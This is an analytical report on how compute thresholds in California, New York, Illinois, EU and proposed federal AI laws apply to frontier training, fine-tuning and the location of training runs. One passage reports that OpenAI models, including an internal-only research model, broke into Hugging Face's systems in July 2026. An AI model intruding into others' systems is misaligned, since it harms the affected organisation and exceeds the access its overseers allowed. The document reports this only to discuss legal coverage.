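David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the threshold. In a post on 17 October, he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarises his argument that the proposed line is about a hundred times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that compliance costs would burden smaller companies most, giving the largest ones an advantage.

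Anthropic replies that its proposal is for large developers. The draft's $500 million revenue test would exclude most start-ups, provided it applies to all the main duties. Without such a test, Sacks would have a strong point, because many start-ups could afford to exceed the compute threshold. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $3.5 million by 2026. Even with the revenue test, a successful start-up could eventually reach $500 million in revenue, but by then it could afford the paperwork.

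McCandlish's disclosure came four days after Sacks's second objection and weakens the comparison with leading models. The gap between 10^25 FLOP and a leading model's training compute is about a hundred times for GPT-6 Astra, but less than ten times for the frontier Claude models that used less than 10^26. A threshold far above 10^25 would miss those Claude models, while one at 10^25 would also cover weaker models that used a lot of compute. Lawmakers can reduce the second problem by adding a revenue test, but that wouldn't extend the law to models below the compute threshold.

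### The rival bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three other serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to have advanced models evaluated and to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

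The comparison doesn't mention a compute threshold in any of the three bills. Whether a developer could avoid a bill by training with less compute will depend on how the bill defines the models it covers. This matters most for the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Waiting for a licence could be a far greater burden than writing a report for California, so a compute threshold in that bill would give developers a much stronger reason to stay below it.

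The SAFE AI Act could affect training more directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, set limits on how quickly capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is one of those inputs, so the office could presumably cap it. A developer would then use less compute because the law required it, rather than to avoid another duty. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

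Amodei now also opposes broad limits on state law. He says a federal bill should mainly set a floor and states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under such a bill, a developer that stayed below a federal threshold might still have to follow stricter state rules.

### A delay that no threshold required

Anthropic has made one large, public change to its training plans, for a stated reason unrelated to compute thresholds. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), in a passage quoted in full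 by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable.

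No American law in force required any of this. California's law doesn't restrict when developers may start a training run. Amodei presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards rules it would like Congress to adopt, so future legislation may have played some part. But those rules are Anthropic's own proposals, and the company could legally have started in November.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably international coordination.

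The delay shows that Anthropic is willing to change a training run for reasons other than cost or performance, and to say so. But the company might not announce a run it had capped for legal reasons, since a safety delay improves its reputation and a legal cap might damage it. Outsiders also can't verify that the run would otherwise have started in November.

The announcement covers when the run will start but not its size. Nesov guesses that it would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times the American threshold.

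## Splitting a run or moving it

Splitting a training run to stay under a compute threshold, or moving it elsewhere, would do little to help a developer avoid a law's duties. The laws add up a model's training across stages, and they mostly depend on where a company offers or uses the model, not on where its chips are. No frontier developer is publicly known to have split or moved a run for legal reasons.

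A separate European limit applies to companies that fine-tune other developers' models. Amazon offers these companies a tool that counts the compute they use towards the limit, and suggests that customers who exceed it could train less.

### What each law adds together

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer, according to the California Legislature's text. New York's rule begins the same way, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether a developer has to count the compute used to generate it.

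The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer merges two models or starts a run from an older model's weights, the total includes the compute that went into the earlier models. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP once merged. Low-precision operations count as much as high-precision ones, so 8-bit arithmetic saves time but doesn't lower the total.

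Erben and colleagues had advised the Commission to count by default all compute that directly updates the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They also warned that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. The final guidelines avoid much of this problem. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final texts, points out that under the final guidelines further training by the original provider never creates a new model.

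Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold, and then improves it:

| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | California | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.8 × 10^25 | Unclear | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.5 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
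| Total | 11.4 × 10^25 | 1.06 or 1.14 × 10^26 | 1.14 × 10^26 |

With post-training included, this model exceeds California's threshold whether or not the compute for the synthetic data counts. If the developer had used only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.04 × 10^26 with it. It would then be unclear whether SB 53 applied, because the law doesn't specify whether to count that compute. The model would have passed the European threshold about a seventh of the way through pretraining.

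### Dividing a run among sites or companies

Dividing a run among data centres doesn't change its total compute. OpenAI spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters, but every operation still counts towards the same model.

Hiring another company to develop the model doesn't help either. The European Commission treats the company that commissioned the model as the provider if it puts the model on the market under its own name. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

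Developers would have little reason to split a training run to stay under a threshold, because the laws add up the compute from every stage. If a developer did so anyway, it would be hard to spot, because a run divided into stages looks like ordinary pretraining followed by post-training.

American law is less clear when one company continues training another's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) must count the compute used to train the original model. Curl thinks the text of SB 53 seems to require this, but notes that the company may not know the figure. This reading could also cover companies lawmakers probably didn't have in mind. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models and might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning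 one for customer service.

Airbnb would be affected only if training the Qwen model had already taken close to California's threshold of 10^26 operations, or more. Qwen2.5 72B, one of the few Qwen models with a fairly reliable compute figure, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations. To take that model over the threshold, Airbnb would have to add more than eleven times as much compute as Alibaba used.

Under the opposite reading, which counts only a company's own fine-tuning, application developers such as Cursor and Harvey could offer models near the frontier with little oversight. Curl would count the total compute but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That seems sensible, although the state would still have to define "substantial."

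Under California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 has no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning.

### The European one-third rule

The EU has a separate rule for downstream modifiers, companies that further train a model first built by another. The European Commission normally considers a modifier to be the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies:

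- original model in the lower tier: 10^23 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP
- original model with systemic risk: 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 10^23 in the first calculation is the amount of compute above which the Commission normally regards a language model as general-purpose.

The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger. A company fine-tuning a large model would therefore reach a fixed limit with much less data than one fine-tuning a small model.

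A company that knows the original model's training compute can fine-tune much more before reaching the limit. A third of Qwen2.5 72B's training compute is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 80 times the fixed limit for lower-tier models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly four times the fixed limit for systemic-risk models. A company that can use that much compute for fine-tuning could train a model above the European threshold from scratch.

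If a modifier of a lower-tier model crosses the limit, its duties are fairly light. It has to document only its own changes and new training data, and apply a copyright policy to that data. But if the original model was in the upper tier, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier takes on the safety duties.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Lawyers at DLA Piper wrote in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that they had already seen fine-tuning quickly change what a model could do with far less than a third of the original compute. If fine-tuners can get what they want with that little compute, few will have to decide whether to stop at the one-third limit.

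### Amazon's compute counter

*Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI*, a post from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduces an open-source tool called the Fine-Tuning FLOPs Meter. The tool works with SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running models. AWS says customers often ask how to tell whether a training job triggers new legal obligations.

Before starting a job, a customer can optionally estimate its compute to see whether it would exceed the limit. During training, the tool counts the tokens and monitors the chips. When training ends, it calculates the total, compares it with the limit and saves a report for the customer's records.

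If the total is too high, AWS advises customers to prepare the documents required of a provider and consider getting legal advice. It says they "might also consider reducing [their] training scope" to stay below the threshold. This is unusually direct advice to train less because of a compute limit. It shows that Amazon thinks some customers might do so, but not that any have.

Most of them would never need to. AWS uses Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3.21 billion parameters, as its example. With full fine-tuning, a customer would reach the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP after:

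3.3 × 10^22 ÷ (6 × 3.21 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^12, or 1.7 trillion tokens

AWS says production jobs typically involve millions of tokens. It estimates that full fine-tuning on 1 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, but its own formula gives 1.9 × 10^16. This thousandfold overestimate makes the limit look closer than it is.

Other choices in the tool could make customers more cautious than the law requires. The tool sets the limit at 30% of the original compute instead of a third. For Llama 3 70B, AWS starts from a minimum estimate of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and gets a limit of 4.5 × 10^23. But Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and a one-third limit of 2.1 × 10^24. A customer who stopped at the tool's limit would use about a fifth of the compute the Commission allows.

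Capping is most plausible when a company trains a large model on a lot of new text, for instance to teach it another language. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the company would reach the fixed limit after about 79 billion tokens, a realistic amount for such a project. But the fixed limit applies only if the company can't estimate the compute used to train the original model, and for many open-weight models it can.

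No fine-tuner is known to have said publicly that it limited its compute because of the one-third rule. Some may have done so quietly, since a company would have little reason to announce it. Even then, the rule would have changed only fine-tuning jobs, which are usually tiny compared with a frontier run.

### What connects a developer to each law

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission counts offering access through an app, a website or a cloud service as placing a model on the market, as well as offering it for download. A company that trains a model in Texas and offers it to customers in Paris is therefore covered, and it normally has to appoint a representative in the EU.

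The Act can also apply when another company brings the model to Europe. If a developer supplies a model to a business outside the EU that builds it into a product for the EU market, the Commission normally considers the developer to be the provider. But if the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products, the business that brought the model to Europe becomes the provider instead.

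Keeping a model in-house may not exempt it from the EU AI Act either. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use and examines the objections, including the Act's exception for scientific research and development.

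Whether the Act covers in-house models became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, quoted in Andrš's (2026) *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš argues that companies can't assume an in-house model is outside the Act. The Commission's wording would probably cover an unreleased model that a company relies on to run its products, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only researchers use for experiments.

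The American state laws connect to developers in different ways:

| Law | Connection | Effect of training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model is on the EU market, which can include some internal uses | None if the model is still offered or used in this way |
| California SB 53 | The developer has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | None, because the text has no location test |
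| New York RAISE Act | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None if the model is still available in New York |

MultiState suggests that New York's location clause could help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the location clause is still in the version the governor signed in March 2026. SB 53 has no such clause, so a company with no business in California might have a better case against that law, but none of the leading American developers is in that position.

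Illinois's law makes moving between states even less useful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will offer their models in these states and across the country. Since the laws are similar, a company can reuse much of its compliance work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) predicts that developers will consider combining their Illinois compliance programmes with those for California and New York.

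A company that trained its models elsewhere would still have to give up customers to escape these laws. Losing the California, New York or EU market would cost a leading developer far more than complying.

### Why the largest clusters are in Memphis and Abilene

Two of the best-known training sites are in states without a compute threshold. xAI trained Grok 3 in Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI has used its site in Abilene, Texas, for its largest run so far. Both companies had their main offices in the San Francisco Bay Area when they chose these sites, so they might appear to have moved their training away from California's rules.

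But speed, land and power are much simpler explanations for building in Memphis and Abilene. In Memphis, xAI took over an empty appliance factory because that was quicker than building a new one, and it brought in gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough power in time. Abilene has plenty of land, and West Texas produces large amounts of wind power and natural gas. Once a company has put 100,000 chips in one place, it will do its largest runs there.

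Electricity alone can outweigh the cost of complying with SB 53. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts, or 324 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in Texas and 18 cents in California, roughly the gap that industrial customers have faced in recent years, the bill would be:

- Texas: 3.24 × 10^8 × $0.06 ≈ $19 million
- California: 3.24 × 10^8 × $0.18 ≈ $58 million

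The difference of about $39 million for a single run is much more than a company is likely to spend on SB 53's reports.

The companies' positions on regulation don't fit a legal explanation either, since all three ended up with clusters outside California whether or not they supported its bills. Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024, while xAI was building its cluster in Memphis. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, yet Amazon built a very large cluster for it in Indiana. OpenAI opposed both bills and chose Texas for its cluster.

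Mistral is building new computing capacity in Europe, although it has more reason than most to worry about the EU's threshold. If the threshold were driving training abroad, one would expect Mistral to build elsewhere.

### The threats to leave California

Opponents of SB 1047 often warned that it would drive AI companies out of California. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Bloomberg reported around the same time that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over the state's rules.

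Wiener replied that leaving would make no difference, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. Anthropic's Dario Amodei dismissed the talk of moving as theatre and a negotiating tactic. They had a strong point, because moving its head office to Texas would not have exempted a company that kept its Californian customers.

Because Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, nobody had to act on the threats. OpenAI stayed and later took more office space in San Francisco. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving for a different reason, the state's scrutiny of the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and in October California's attorney general announced that the company had committed to staying. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, and no leading developer is publicly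 known to have left because of that law.

These threats concerned offices and staff. They are poor evidence about training runs, since OpenAI could already train in another state without moving its headquarters.

### Models withheld from Europe

Some companies have kept AI products out of the EU, and a company that does this thoroughly can avoid the AI Act. But choosing where to release a model is different from choosing how to train it, and the best-known cases involved other laws.

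In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. According to Axios, Meta's concern was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, not the AI Act. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator had asked Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

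Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, withheld the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU but let Europeans use products that contained them. Under the guidelines the Commission published the following year, this might not count as ruling out use in the EU, so Meta probably didn't write the licence with those rules in mind.

The sizes of the models also make the compute threshold an unlikely reason. Meta built the larger Llama 3.2 vision model on Llama 3.1 70B, which used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The vision training would have had to add more than half as much again to reach the European threshold. Llama 4, which Meta withheld from the EU on similar terms in April 2025, came in two versions with 17 billion active parameters each:

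- Scout, trained on about 40 trillion tokens: 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP
- Maverick, trained on about 22 trillion tokens: 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Other delays had similar causes. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024 over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and began offering them on iPhones there the next spring. Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 after questions from the Irish data protection regulator.

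Meta offered Europeans Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model well above the European threshold, within days of telling Axios that it would withhold its multimodal models.
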